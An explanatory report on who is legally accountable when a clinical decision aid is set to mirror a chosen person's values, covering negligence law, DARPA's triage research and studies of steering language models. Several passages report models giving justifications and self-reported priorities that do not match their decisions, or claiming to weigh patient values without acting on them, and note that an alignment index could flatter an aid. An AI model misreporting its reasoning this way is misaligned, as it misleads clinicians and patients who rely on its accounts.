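# Who is accountable when a clinical decision aid is set to mirror a chosen person's values

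## What is a decision aid set to mirror a person's values, and what does accountability mean in law?

A clinical decision aid is software that recommends or makes a choice about a patient's care. These choices often involve competing goods, such as a longer life and a more comfortable one. The aid's value setting is the part of its configuration that determines how it weighs them. A hospital, an insurer or a military service can choose the setting so that the aid decides roughly as a particular person would, such as a respected consultant, the senior medic of a unit or the patient. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded work on this idea for battlefield triage. If a value setting contributes to harm, someone may be legally accountable, but it is not obvious who. Most of the relevant law developed around mistakes of fact, so much of what lawyers can say about value settings is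 inference.

*Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024) opens with a choice that facts alone do not settle. A primary care doctor has one free half-hour tomorrow, and an administrator urgently wants two patients seen. One is a 58-year-old man with osteoporosis and high cholesterol, who takes a drug for each. The other is a 72-year-old man with diabetes, who takes metformin and insulin and has an HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, of 9.2%. A doctor who puts urgency first might see the older man, one who counts the years of life still to gain might lean towards the younger, and a third might ask which of them is more likely to need an expensive hospital stay. Kohane concludes that triage has no single gold standard. Software that ranks the two men still applies some weighting to these considerations, whether or not anyone chose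 it.

### Errors of fact and divergences of value

A decision aid can make an error of fact, such as missing a tumour or putting a patient's chance of survival at 60% when the evidence supports 10%. Better information would expose the mistake. A value divergence is a defensible choice that other competent people with the same information would not have made.

Medicine has had terms for this since the 1950s, when decision analysts began to separate the probability of an outcome from its utility, meaning how much somebody values it. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a 14-year-old boy who is short, though not remarkably so, and whose parents might want growth hormone for him. The disagreement about such a boy is partly factual, since experts use different hormone thresholds for the diagnosis, but at least as much of it is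 about what the treatment is worth. A specialist may weigh the rare side effects of two years of daily injections against little or no gain in adult height, while the boy may think even a chance of two centimetres justifies the trouble. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4, a language model, the same case each time and instructed it to take the standpoint of the physician, then the insurer, then the parents. Kohane, a co-author of the article, later gave a similar demonstration in a talk. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) reports that changing only the frame of reference changed the AI's judgment of the same patient.

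*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 American physicians with twelve language models on 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In 24 of the 50, neither option won more than 70% of the physicians' votes. The researchers designed the cases to be hard, so this figure does not show how often doctors split like this in everyday practice, but it does show that qualified doctors can disagree about the same case. When given the same case ten times, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in about four-fifths of the cases, including ones that sharply divided the doctors. Four of the models also gave the patient's autonomy far less weight than the pooled physicians did, between 6% and 13% against nearly 44%. An aid that nobody has deliberately set therefore still favors some values over others, and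 it is likely to favor the same ones for every patient.

Facts and values are harder to separate in clinical practice than in theory. *Burying our mistakes*, an article on prognosis after brain injury, reports that a physician's belief that severe disability is likely is one of the strongest predictors that life support will be stopped. It also cites research in which physicians tend to be too pessimistic about prognosis. A doctor who stops life support early may be acting on a view about which lives are worth living, a mistake about the odds, or both. An aid built from that doctor's past decisions could copy the mistake along with the values. This matters in law because a claimant can use statistics to prove a mistake about the odds but has no comparable way to prove that a weighting of values was wrong.

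### The parties

Six parties can be involved in one recommendation. The developer builds and supplies the aid, and the deployer puts it to use. The chooser selects the value setting and may be a committee, a head of department, or the developer itself if nobody changes the default. The chosen person is the one whose values the aid mirrors, and may never meet the patients. The last two are the treating clinician, who follows or overrides the recommendation, and the patient.

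How much the treating clinician does depends on the aid. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, describes a spectrum from assistive systems, which support a clinician's decision, to autonomous ones, which recommend or decide without direct human oversight. Its guidance treats AI as a support for clinical judgment, not a substitute, unless someone has explicitly authorised otherwise.

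One person may fill several of these roles. In Kohane's study, Kohane ran the experiment and chose to copy the values of a single clinician, himself, whom the paper identifies by his initials, ISK. A hospital that writes its own software is both developer and deployer. Where an aid mirrors the patient's values, the patient is also the chosen person. These overlaps probably matter in law, though this is an inference. A consultant who sets an aid to her own preferences and then follows it looks much like one who decided without an aid. When different people fill the roles, the person whose values shaped the decision may have no duty to the patient.

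### An invented case

In this invented case, a hospital buys an intensive-care aid from a software company. A hospital committee sets it to mirror Dr A, a senior colleague who favours long trials of aggressive treatment. One night Dr B is on duty when an 82-year-old arrives, critically ill and unable to take part in the decision. The aid recommends full treatment, Dr B accepts the recommendation, and the patient survives with severe disability. Other competent doctors would have advised palliative care, which aims at comfort. Nobody made a factual error. The aid's estimate of the patient's chances was sound, and it recommended what Dr A would have chosen.

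The disagreement in this story is realistic. In *Impact of advance directives on the variability between intensivists*, Smirdec, Jourdain and colleagues (2020) asked 123 French intensive-care doctors ten questions about limiting life support for each of eight real, chronically ill patients placed in imagined emergencies. They scored the answers from 0, for no limits on treatment, to 10. The doctors then answered again after seeing each patient's written wishes, which brought the total to 19,680 decisions. The written wishes raised the average score from 4.92 to 6.02, towards less treatment, but the spread between doctors did not shrink significantly, and their agreement fell from moderate to weak. None of the characteristics recorded about the doctors, including religion and experience, explained their choices. These were online questionnaires with no family present, so real decisions may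 vary less or more. In interviews for *Physician-related variability in end-of-life decisions* (Block and Nordenskjöld Syrous, 2020), 19 Swedish specialists also reported that an outcome one doctor found acceptable could be unacceptable to another.

Doctors disagree about when to consider limiting life-sustaining treatment. *Limiting life-sustaining treatment for very old ICU patients* (Beil, van Heerden and colleagues, 2023) collected the views of intensivists from ten countries and regions on a fictional 87-year-old woman whose kidneys fail on her second day in intensive care and who has a stroke on the sixth. The Australian, English and Norwegian doctors would consider limits when her kidneys failed, while the Polish doctor would do so after the stroke. The English guidance cited in the paper recognises no absolute obligation to prolong life regardless of the consequences for the patient.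 An aid set to mirror Dr A offers every doctor on the rota only one position from this range.

### Answering for harm

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, sets out a view of how existing law handles harm from AI. It covers only harms that nobody intended. The Taskforce is industry-led, and technology barristers wrote the statement, which was published in July 2026 after a public consultation. The statement does not bind judges, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have cited the Taskforce's earlier work on cryptoassets and digital securities. The statement starts from the position that an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot itself be liable, which means that any liability must fall on someone else.

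Where no contract applies, the claim is usually in negligence. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a sufficiently foreseeable loss. American courts require much the same. The invented case shows where each element applies, though everything said about it is inferred from general rules.

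Dr B clearly owed the patient a duty of care because Dr B was treating the patient, and the use of software changes little about that. It is much less clear whether the company, the committee members and Dr A owed one, since none of them was treating the patient in person.

Breach means falling below the standard of care, the level of care the law requires. *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co's reading of the statement for clinical claims, explains that courts will need expert evidence of what a reasonable professional would have done in the same task and situation. If a scan was misread, the experts can look at the scan. In the invented case, one honest expert would say she would have treated the patient and another would say he would have advised comfort care, so the outcome depends on how the court deals with disagreement between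 respectable professional opinions.

To establish causation, the claimant must prove on the balance of probabilities that the breach led to the harm, which means showing what would probably have happened with reasonable care. Clyde & Co warn that this may be difficult if nobody can reproduce what the AI would have generated if used properly. Here someone would have to rerun the aid with a different value setting, then persuade the court that Dr B would have followed the new recommendation too.

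Damage is the most unusual element in this case. A claimant normally compares the patient's condition with the better health they would otherwise have had. Here, the 82-year-old would probably have died if Dr B had chosen palliative care. A lawyer would therefore have to argue that survival in this condition is worse than death, or claim for something narrower, such as the pain of the treatment. The court could accept the first argument only by making the same kind of value judgment on which the doctors differed.

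Product liability concerns the product supplied, so Dr B's care or carelessness would not be the issue. Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a claimant need not prove fault, but must show that the product was less safe than people generally are entitled to expect and that this defect caused the injury. The Act was written for tangible goods and fits pure software badly. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, open until 14 January 2027, provisionally proposes to include software and AI systems in the definition of a product. Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* explains that a new EU directive already includes them, for products placed on the market after its December 2026 deadline.

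American courts have also hesitated to treat software as a product. Neel Guha and Michelle Mello reviewed 803 court cases for Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) and studied 51 decisions about physical injury from AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. The claims generally concerned defects in software that manages care or resources, physicians' use of software in deciding on care, and malfunctions in software inside medical devices. Dr B's reliance on the aid would fall into the second group, but law developed from cases about defects and malfunctions is hard to apply to an aid that worked exactly as its chooser intended.

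Regulators decide whether software counts as a medical device and, if it does, what evidence the developer must produce before selling it. Regulation may prevent harm, but it does not compensate people who are harmed. In the United States it can even block compensation, because federal approval of certain devices bars some injury claims in state courts.

### Blame, payment and explanation

Legal liability is narrower than moral responsibility in some cases and wider in others. If the committee picked Dr A because he spoke the loudest, its members did something blameworthy even before any patient came to harm, but a negligence claim requires damage. Conversely, an employer can be liable for an employee's negligence without having done anything wrong itself, and a producer can be liable for a defect that reasonable care would not have prevented. Someone other than the liable party may also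 pay the compensation. NHS Resolution's existing indemnity schemes extend to care that involves AI, which determines who pays a successful claim but not who was at fault.

A duty to explain is separate from both. Dr B might owe the family an honest account of why treatment continued, and could give one without being liable for anything. The aid's own explanation may be of little use. When Kohane asked three language models to justify their triage choices afterwards, all three cited the principle of favouring the worst-off for the same pair of patients, a 43-year-old with breast cancer and a 71-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, even though two had put the cancer patient first and the third had chosen the other. Kohane acknowledges that the models may simply have picked principles from the list in his prompt. Explaining the aid before the decision is more promising. The University of Minnesota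 Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes a proposal, from a group that Kohane led, for labels that show the priorities built into a clinical tool. A label on the invented hospital's aid would have told Dr B whose values the aid was set to mirror.

It is also possible that nobody is liable. The Law Commission raised this possibility for AI in general in a July 2025 discussion paper. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* quotes the paper on harms for which "no natural or legal person is liable". For a value setting, an accountability gap exists when harm is traceable to the setting but the law can make no person or body answer for it. A speaker quoted in the Law Gazette on the Taskforce's statement thought such gaps more theoretical than real, since in practice someone has always decided to use the AI. He also acknowledged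 an awkward example that people had raised in the consultation, in which the decision to deploy was reasonable but harm still followed. The invented case fits that example if the committee acted reasonably in choosing Dr A and Dr B acted reasonably in accepting the recommendation.

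## How is an aid set to one person's values, and how faithfully does it follow them?

The invented case assumed that the aid recommended what Dr A would have chosen. In a real dispute, somebody would have to prove that. Researchers can steer a language model's choices towards a described set of values, but this works better on some models than on others. Few studies measure fidelity, meaning how closely the aid's choices match those the chosen person would make.

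### Measuring a person

The most developed attempt is In the Moment, DARPA's programme on battlefield triage. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) presented it as research for situations with no single right answer, where two experienced military leaders might decide differently. DARPA (2023) expected the work to support both fully automated decisions and semi-automated ones that a human could override. The difference matters for liability because, when the aid is fully automated, no one is in Dr B's position.

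To measure a person's values, a researcher describes two casualties, perhaps an attacker and his victim, and asks whom the person would treat first. A series of such scenarios produces a score on each of several decision attributes, which are tendencies that distinguish one decision-maker from another. Software then steers a language model towards those scores, and researchers calculate an alignment score for how well the model's choices match the person's. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, describes the alignment score as a way of establishing appropriate trust in the system.

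The programme's later work used four attributes, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define as follows:

- Merit focus is how far someone prioritises patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus is how far someone prioritises patients who are close to their own military unit.
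- Personal safety is how far someone puts their own safety first when danger threatens during triage.
- Search or stay is how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found.

None of these is the choice in the invented case, between a longer life and a more comfortable one. A hospital that wanted to copy Dr A would need different attributes, different scenarios, and some evidence that his answers to those scenarios predict what he does on the ward. The military work is encouraging on that last point. McVay and colleagues report that participants' scores predicted their behaviour in a freer virtual-reality triage exercise, including the order in which they treated casualties and their decisions about evacuation.

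### Steering the model

The simplest way to set an aid to someone's values is to instruct it to take that person's standpoint, as Yu and colleagues did with GPT-4 in the case of the short boy. GPT-4's assessments changed with the standpoint, but Yu and colleagues did not compare them with the choices of any actual insurer or parent. This kind of instruction leaves the model to fill in what such a person would want.

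In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) gave the model a description of an attribute instead of a role. The prompt defined the attribute and described how someone high or low on it behaves. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. Each scenario offered choices that a person high or low on the attribute would make. To make the answers more consistent, the researchers also ran the model five times with the "high" prompt and five times with the "low" one. If the target was high fairness, each answer from the high-fairness prompt counted as a vote for the chosen option, and each answer from the low-fairness prompt counted as a vote against it.

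The best of the four models, Llama 2 13B, started at about 50% accuracy, which is what a model scores if it gives the same answer whatever the target. The prompt alone raised its accuracy to 80% on high targets and 76% on low ones, and the voting raised these to 83% and 86%. Falcon-7B barely improved with the same prompt and voting. It was also easier to get models to follow protocol or continue treating a current patient than to make them risk-averse or utilitarian, though the protocol result rests on only three scenarios.

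Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, built the prompting method into a tool that displays two settings side by side. In one of their scenarios, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without a value setting, the model treated the thief first because of his injuries. When set to high moral desert, it treated the other person, and its justification cited that person's greater "moral merit". Across the triage scenarios, the prompt raised average accuracy from about 50% to between 66% and 75% on four open models, so even the most accurate model picked the wrong option for its setting in one scenario out of four. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on risk aversion stayed at 50%.

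These scenarios test whether a model can follow a label such as "high fairness". The researchers wrote the choices so that people would find the right label obvious. Dr A's views on an 82-year-old in intensive care are unlikely to be as clear, so accuracy on the labels is probably an upper limit on how faithfully a model can follow a person's values. This is an inference, because neither study measured both.

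A later method uses the language model to score the options but not to choose among them. In *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the model scores every option on every attribute from 0 to 1, using five similar worked examples as a guide. The value setting is a list of target scores on the same scale, and a simple calculation then picks the option whose scores are closest to them.

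Suppose, with invented figures, that the target is 0.8 for merit focus and 0.2 for affiliation focus. The model scores one option at 0.9 and 0.6, and another at 0.6 and 0.3. The distance from the target is the square root of the summed squared differences:

- Option 1: √((0.9 − 0.8)² + (0.6 − 0.2)²) = √0.17 ≈ 0.41
- Option 2: √((0.6 − 0.8)² + (0.3 − 0.2)²) = √0.05 ≈ 0.22

The aid recommends option 2. If the target had been 0.9 and 0.6, it would have recommended option 1, and anyone with the stored scores could confirm this with a calculator. Kitware, the software company that developed the method, says in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that it used this approach in the programme's triage phase. The design would appeal to a court because it separates the target from the model's scoring of the options. But if the model scored option 1 wrongly on affiliation, the arithmetic would still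 produce the wrong recommendation.

Developers can also put the values into the model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, using a small set of human decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Fine-tuning brought the models' choices substantially closer to those of the human group, though not to those of any particular member. It also made the values harder to inspect, because they are stored in the model's numerical weights, where nobody can read them as they could a prompt or a list of scores.

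The kidney study also found that, across a set of 14 choices, people picked the less popular patient in 17% of their responses, while the models did so in 0.2% to 6% before fine-tuning. A group will always disagree more than a single doctor does with himself, but real doctors also waver. An aid that always resolves a close case the same way may be more consistent than the person it copies.

### What the medics' trust shows

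McVay and colleagues evaluated the military method with personnel from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. They recruited 75 people, mostly combat medics, and analysed data from 64. The aligned system matched its target on all four attributes significantly better than a baseline system with no value setting. It also did better on several combinations of two attributes and on four-attribute targets taken from real participants. The last result is the programme's most direct evidence about copying individuals, but a system can beat the baseline and still miss the person's choice fairly often.

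Each participant then saw decisions from a system aligned with their own profile, from the baseline and from a misaligned system, and rated how much they trusted each one. Trust rose with alignment, but only weakly. The correlation was 0.22 when the target had one attribute and 0.23 when it had several, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the ratings. When participants had to choose which system to delegate to, they preferred the aligned one to the baseline in 85% of the decisions. According to Kitware, the programme's second phase aimed to raise this preference from 60% to 85%.

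The 85% and the small correlations do not conflict, because a forced choice can produce a large majority from a modest difference. Neither measures how faithfully the system follows a person's values. People may trust a system because its choices seem competent, or because the alternative seems worse. In this experiment, the person judging the system was also the person it was meant to resemble, whereas in the invented hospital Dr B would be judging an aid that mirrors Dr A. If Dr B came to trust it, that might show only that its choices resembled Dr B's own.

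British scientists have tried the same method. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 notice from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes trials held in October 2025 at Colchester and Brize Norton. The attributes included quality and quantity of life, which are much closer to the choice in the invented case. Participants reviewed decisions made by a "medic" and said whether they would delegate to it. The researchers told them only afterwards that the medic was an AI, which should keep general attitudes to AI out of the answers. The notice gives no results.

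### Agreement with one doctor

Kohane tested models against his own decisions, which is closer to the question a court would ask. In July 2024 he had three models choose who should be seen first in each of 200 pairs of simulated patients. He then showed them his decisions on 100 other pairs, told them to generalise from these, and ran the 200 pairs again. Each model did the task three times before seeing his decisions and three times after.

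He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. If both answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.17 means agreeing on roughly 58 pairs in 100. The averages follow, with the figure from before the examples given first.

| Model | All pairs | Hard pairs | Easy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 → 0.26 | 0.01 → 0.11 | 0.32 → 0.40 |
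| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 → 0.14 | 0.06 → −0.02 | 0.34 → 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.22 → 0.04 |

After seeing the doctor's decisions, GPT-4o agreed with him more, but the other two models agreed with him less, and Claude ended up barely above chance. On the hard pairs, where a doctor's values presumably matter most, no model scored above 0.11.

The models did much better when the doctor's priorities followed an obvious order of severity. On 20 pairs drawn from groups with mild, serious and life-shortening conditions, Claude agreed with him every time, and examples raised GPT-4o's agreement from 0.60 to 0.83. Kohane then changed the standard so that any patient with eye pain went first. Agreement dropped for all three models, and examples lowered GPT-4o's further, from 0.25 to 0.17. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to copy Dr A in particular, because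 what distinguishes him from his colleagues is probably more like the eye-pain rule than the order of severity.

Kohane also proposed a single score for how well a model responds to such efforts, the Alignment Compliance Index:

ACI = (C₂ − C₁) + λ × (P₂ − P₁)

C is the model's average agreement with the doctor, and P is its average agreement with itself across repeated runs. The subscripts 1 and 2 mean before and after the attempt at alignment. λ is the weight given to self-agreement, which Kohane set to 1. For GPT-4o on the main task, agreement with the doctor rose from 0.17 to 0.26 and self-agreement rose from −0.14 to 0.19. The index is therefore 0.09 + 0.33 = 0.42, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the gain in self-agreement.

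That feature can mislead. In another test, Kohane told the models to decide by quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length of life with its quality. GPT-4o then gave identical answers in every run, so its self-agreement rose from −0.14 to 1.00, while its agreement with the doctor fell from 0.17 to 0.09. Its index was 1.07, the highest in the study. The fall in agreement is unsurprising, since the doctor had not used that rule. But a developer could truthfully advertise a high index for an aid that had come to agree less with the chosen person.

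These figures give little evidence of how well a current model would copy the doctor, because the models date from 2024, Kohane used them through their public chat pages, and three runs of one doctor's cases are a small sample. But it is still useful to test an aid this way, against the person's own decisions on cases the aid has not seen. A full test would also measure how often the doctor agrees with himself on a second pass, because no aid can reasonably be expected to match a person more closely than he matches himself.

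### Acknowledging values without acting on them

An aid can also be given a patient's values as a sentence about what he or she wants. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model received one cancer case and one heart case, once with no stated preference and once with each of twelve preferences, such as quality of life over length. In each of the 104 trials, the model recommended a course of action and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

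With no preference stated, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while Claude and Gemini averaged 2.0, so a hospital could change how far its aid leans towards treatment just by changing supplier. In every trial with a stated preference, the model's output recorded that it had acknowledged the patient's values, but the aggressiveness ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Basu writes that this is 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, but his own index gives 13% to 27%, which is correct if the largest possible shift is four points.

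The models did not always move in the right direction either. Basu had predicted a direction for eight of the twelve preferences. DeepSeek-R1 moved as predicted on all eight, GPT-5.2 and Claude on six, and Gemini on five. He also tried six changes to GPT-5.2's instructions. Making the model list the patient's values before reasoning slightly reduced how much it moved. Making it score each treatment against several criteria corrected the direction for one more preference. None of the improvements was statistically significant.

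A small shift may be appropriate, because a patient who wants more say in the decision has not asked for milder treatment. Consistent with this, autonomy statements produced the smallest movement, while statements about risk and quality of life produced the largest. The study was a pilot that used two cases, ran each condition once, and relied on the models' own ratings of their recommendations, which no clinician checked. It still shows that a line in the record stating that the aid considered the patient's wishes is weak evidence that those wishes affected the recommendation.

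Chandak and colleagues found something similar with VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 dilemmas. Their physicians disagreed about the dilemmas, but each model nearly always gave the same answer when run again on the same case. The models' written explanations still covered most of the values on both sides before giving that answer. A family reading one of these explanations might think the answer could have gone either way, when ten more runs would probably have produced the same one.

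Chandak and colleagues then tested what would change that answer. Running the original cases again changed 3% of the choices in three leading models, and rewording the passages about values changed fewer than 9%. Reversing the values in those passages changed 23%. The models therefore responded to values as well as wording, but the recommendation stayed the same in roughly three out of four cases after the reversal. Other features of some of those cases may have justified the answer. The researchers did not test whether an instruction could change a model's priorities, which they describe as an open question.

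### Results on newer models

Two studies from 2026 tackle part of that question by reducing values to a ratio of costs. A doctor deciding whether to send someone to hospital can make two mistakes: missing an emergency, or referring a patient who did not need to go. How bad the one is compared with the other is a value judgment. Once somebody has made it, the rest is arithmetic. The doctor should refer whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds

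cost of a needless referral ÷ (cost of a needless referral + cost of a missed emergency).

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold for referral is a 1 in 11 chance of an emergency, or about 9%. If the reverse is true, the threshold is 10 in 11, or about 91%. Researchers can also infer the ratio from a model's decisions. They ask the model for the probability in one conversation and for its decision in another, then calculate which ratio best explains its decisions over many cases.

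Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used this approach on four diagnostic tasks with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. When they told the models which costs to adopt, the decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far. GPT-5's decisions moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of the settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. The models also described their own priorities poorly. The costs they reported when asked matched 24% to 58% of their decisions, while the costs calculated from their behaviour matched 61% to 82%.

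When the researchers supplied the true probability of disease, which is purely factual, the weighting implied by the models' decisions also changed, and the models became less inclined to put off a diagnosis. An expert witness who wanted to correct an aid's facts without changing its values might find the two hard to separate.

By July, some models were doing better. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave six models seven different cost ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, on 1,248 versions of emergency triage cases. GPT-5.4 followed the requested ratio closely, even with little reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek V4 models also did so when they reasoned before answering, but barely responded to the ratio when they didn't. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction at every level but not far enough, particularly at the extremes.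 A committee that set one of these Claude models to treat a missed emergency as a hundred times worse than the opposite error would have got a policy that gave missed emergencies less weight than it had requested.

When the prompt gave no ratio, the implied ratio varied with the model and the reasoning level. This makes it harder to decide who chose the values, because a technician who lowers the reasoning level to save money may change the value setting without knowing it exists.

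The July study also shows how easily the effect of a value setting can be mistaken for poor diagnosis. Earlier research had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, identified only 48% of clear emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of the other cases. Yamin and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, was good at ranking cases by urgency. Telling it that a missed emergency was five or ten times worse raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly half, without more needless referrals. Much of the failure therefore appears to come from how missed emergencies were weighted against needless referrals, but not all of it, because the service caught fewer emergencies than the model's own probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms.

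This is good evidence that strong recent models can follow a given cost ratio, but not that they can follow a person's values. A cost ratio covers one trade-off between two mistakes, and the study did not take its ratios from any individual doctor. Dr A's preference for long trials of treatment might depend on the patient's age, the family, the diagnosis and how the last such case went. Somebody would first have to reduce all that to a setting, and parts of Dr A's values can be lost in that step, before the model is used.

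### What a court would need to know

If the family in the invented case sued, the experts would have to establish how the hospital set the aid, whether the aid followed that setting, and whether the setting changed the recommendation. This is an inference from the general rules on breach and causation, because the research above was not designed for litigation.

The court could not tell from the name "Dr A" on a menu how the hospital had configured the aid. It would need the prompt, list of scores or training examples the hospital used, the model's version and reasoning level, and Dr A's answers to the test scenarios, if he gave any. If a committee only instructed the model to decide as Dr A would, and included nothing about his views, it mostly adopted the model's prediction of how a senior intensivist would decide.

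Experts could test whether the aid followed its setting by comparing its choices with Dr A's decisions on other patients, excluding any that the developer used to configure it. They would want to run each case several times and include enough cases like the 82-year-old's to judge how well the aid follows him on that type of decision. Dr A could testify about what he would have done for her, but he would already know the outcome. The aid's own account of its priorities deserves little weight, because such accounts were a poor match for the decisions of the models tested in May.

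An aid may follow Dr A's values faithfully and still make the same recommendation it would have made without them. The rerun needed to prove causation should therefore cover the same patient, once with the setting removed and once with the values of a colleague who favours comfort care. If the aid recommends full treatment every time, the choice of Dr A had no effect on the recommendation, and a claim against the committee would be hard to sustain on causation. If the recommendation changes, the next question is how Dr B would probably have responded. With the arithmetic method of Adams and colleagues, this comparison requires only the stored scores and a new target.

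Checking how a prompted model behaved requires rerunning that model, which may no longer exist. Yamin and colleagues could not rerun the version of ChatGPT Health that had missed the emergencies, because it was no longer available to the public and its instructions and exact configuration were undisclosed, so they used the model reportedly underlying it. A hospital could have the same problem when someone brings a claim if it has kept no copy of its configuration and has no agreement with the developer to preserve the version it used.

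## Which value choices does the law leave to clinicians?

Even if the experts establish that the invented hospital's aid followed Dr A's values and that those values changed its recommendation, the family would still have to show that somebody made a choice the law did not allow. English and American law leave many value choices to the medical profession, reserve others for the patient, and prohibit a few whoever makes them. Courts and legislators wrote most of these rules with human decisions in mind, so what follows about value settings is inference unless it is attributed to a court or regulator.

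### Where the profession decides in England

Under the English test from Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice he or she followed. In that case, as Berz (2026) describes in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, staff gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or manual restraint, and the convulsions severely injured him. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions, and the hospital was not liable. Their disagreement was partly about which danger to accept, because the drugs carried a small risk of death.

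In Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority, the House of Lords held that a judge may not find negligence merely because he or she prefers one respectable body of opinion to another. This rule settles the question of negligence for most value choices. If some competent intensivists would continue treatment and others would stop, neither group is negligent merely because the other disagrees.

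The House of Lords limited this freedom in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), holding that a court need not accept a professional opinion that has no logical basis. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with croup when his breathing failed, his heart stopped and he suffered catastrophic brain damage. The senior registrar had not come when a nurse called her, but she said that even if she had, she would not have put a breathing tube into his airway. Experts disagreed about whether that would have been negligent. The Lords found that the opinion against inserting a tube had a logical basis, and the claim failed. Lord Browne-Wilkinson expected that judges would rarely be able to reject the views of distinguished experts on this ground.

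He said in his speech that where a practice involves weighing risks against benefits, a reasonable view presupposes that the experts have weighed them. This matters a good deal for value settings. Berz cites a later case, Marriott v West Midlands HA, in which the court rejected a GP's weighing despite expert evidence in the GP's favour. The GP had not sent a man with a head injury back to hospital. The chance of serious harm was small, but the harm would have been so grave that the court found the decision indefensible.

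A court could apply the same reasoning to the ratio an aid uses to weigh needless referrals against missed emergencies. An aid that treats a needless referral as ten times worse than a missed emergency recommends hospital only when the chance of an emergency exceeds about 91%. An expert would struggle to defend that threshold for a suspected bleed in the brain. A court would probably accept a less extreme ratio, because rejecting it would mean deciding how many needless referrals one missed emergency is worth, and Bolitho contains no method for that.

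### Custom and competence in the United States

American courts traditionally judged doctors by what doctors customarily do. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, gives the two usual reasons for this deference: lay juries should not condemn practices that doctors widely follow, and the public can trust doctors to put patients' interests ahead of their own income. Neither reason shows that a doctor is better placed than a patient to judge what a year of life with severe disability is worth.

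Where doctors disagree, many states protect one who follows a respectable minority or a recognised second school of thought, but the states differ on how large the minority must be. In Jones v Chidester (1992), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court required the support of a considerable number of recognised and respected professionals. That support is hard to show because, as Peters points out, experts often do not know what fraction of doctors would have acted as the defendant did. A survey like the one by Chandak and colleagues, which counts how many physicians choose each side of a dilemma, could help if it covered the kind of decision in dispute.

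In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. Restatements do not bind courts, but courts often follow them. Section 5 requires care that similar providers in a comparable situation would regard as competent. Custom is relevant but no longer decisive. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) describes this as a shift from what physicians do to what they should do. The change is modest for much of the country. Peters counts twelve jurisdictions that had expressly rejected reliance on custom by 2000, and nine more that had endorsed a reasonable-physician standard.

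The restatement does not let judges impose their own weighting of risks. Washington's Supreme Court did something close to that in Helling v Carey (1974). An ophthalmologist had not tested a 32-year-old woman for glaucoma because the profession did not routinely screen people under 40, whose risk of the disease was one in 25,000. She went blind. The court held the doctor negligent despite his following the custom, reasoning that the test was inexpensive and harmless. A comment in the restatement describes the case as anomalous, according to Healthcare Perspectives Blog.

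Lawyers still disagree about how much the new standard leaves to juries. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, a 2025 article in the journal JAMA, reads it as allowing juries to override customary practices that fall short of contemporary standards. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2026), written by one of the restatement's drafters, instead stresses that the test is still what other professionals regard as competent.

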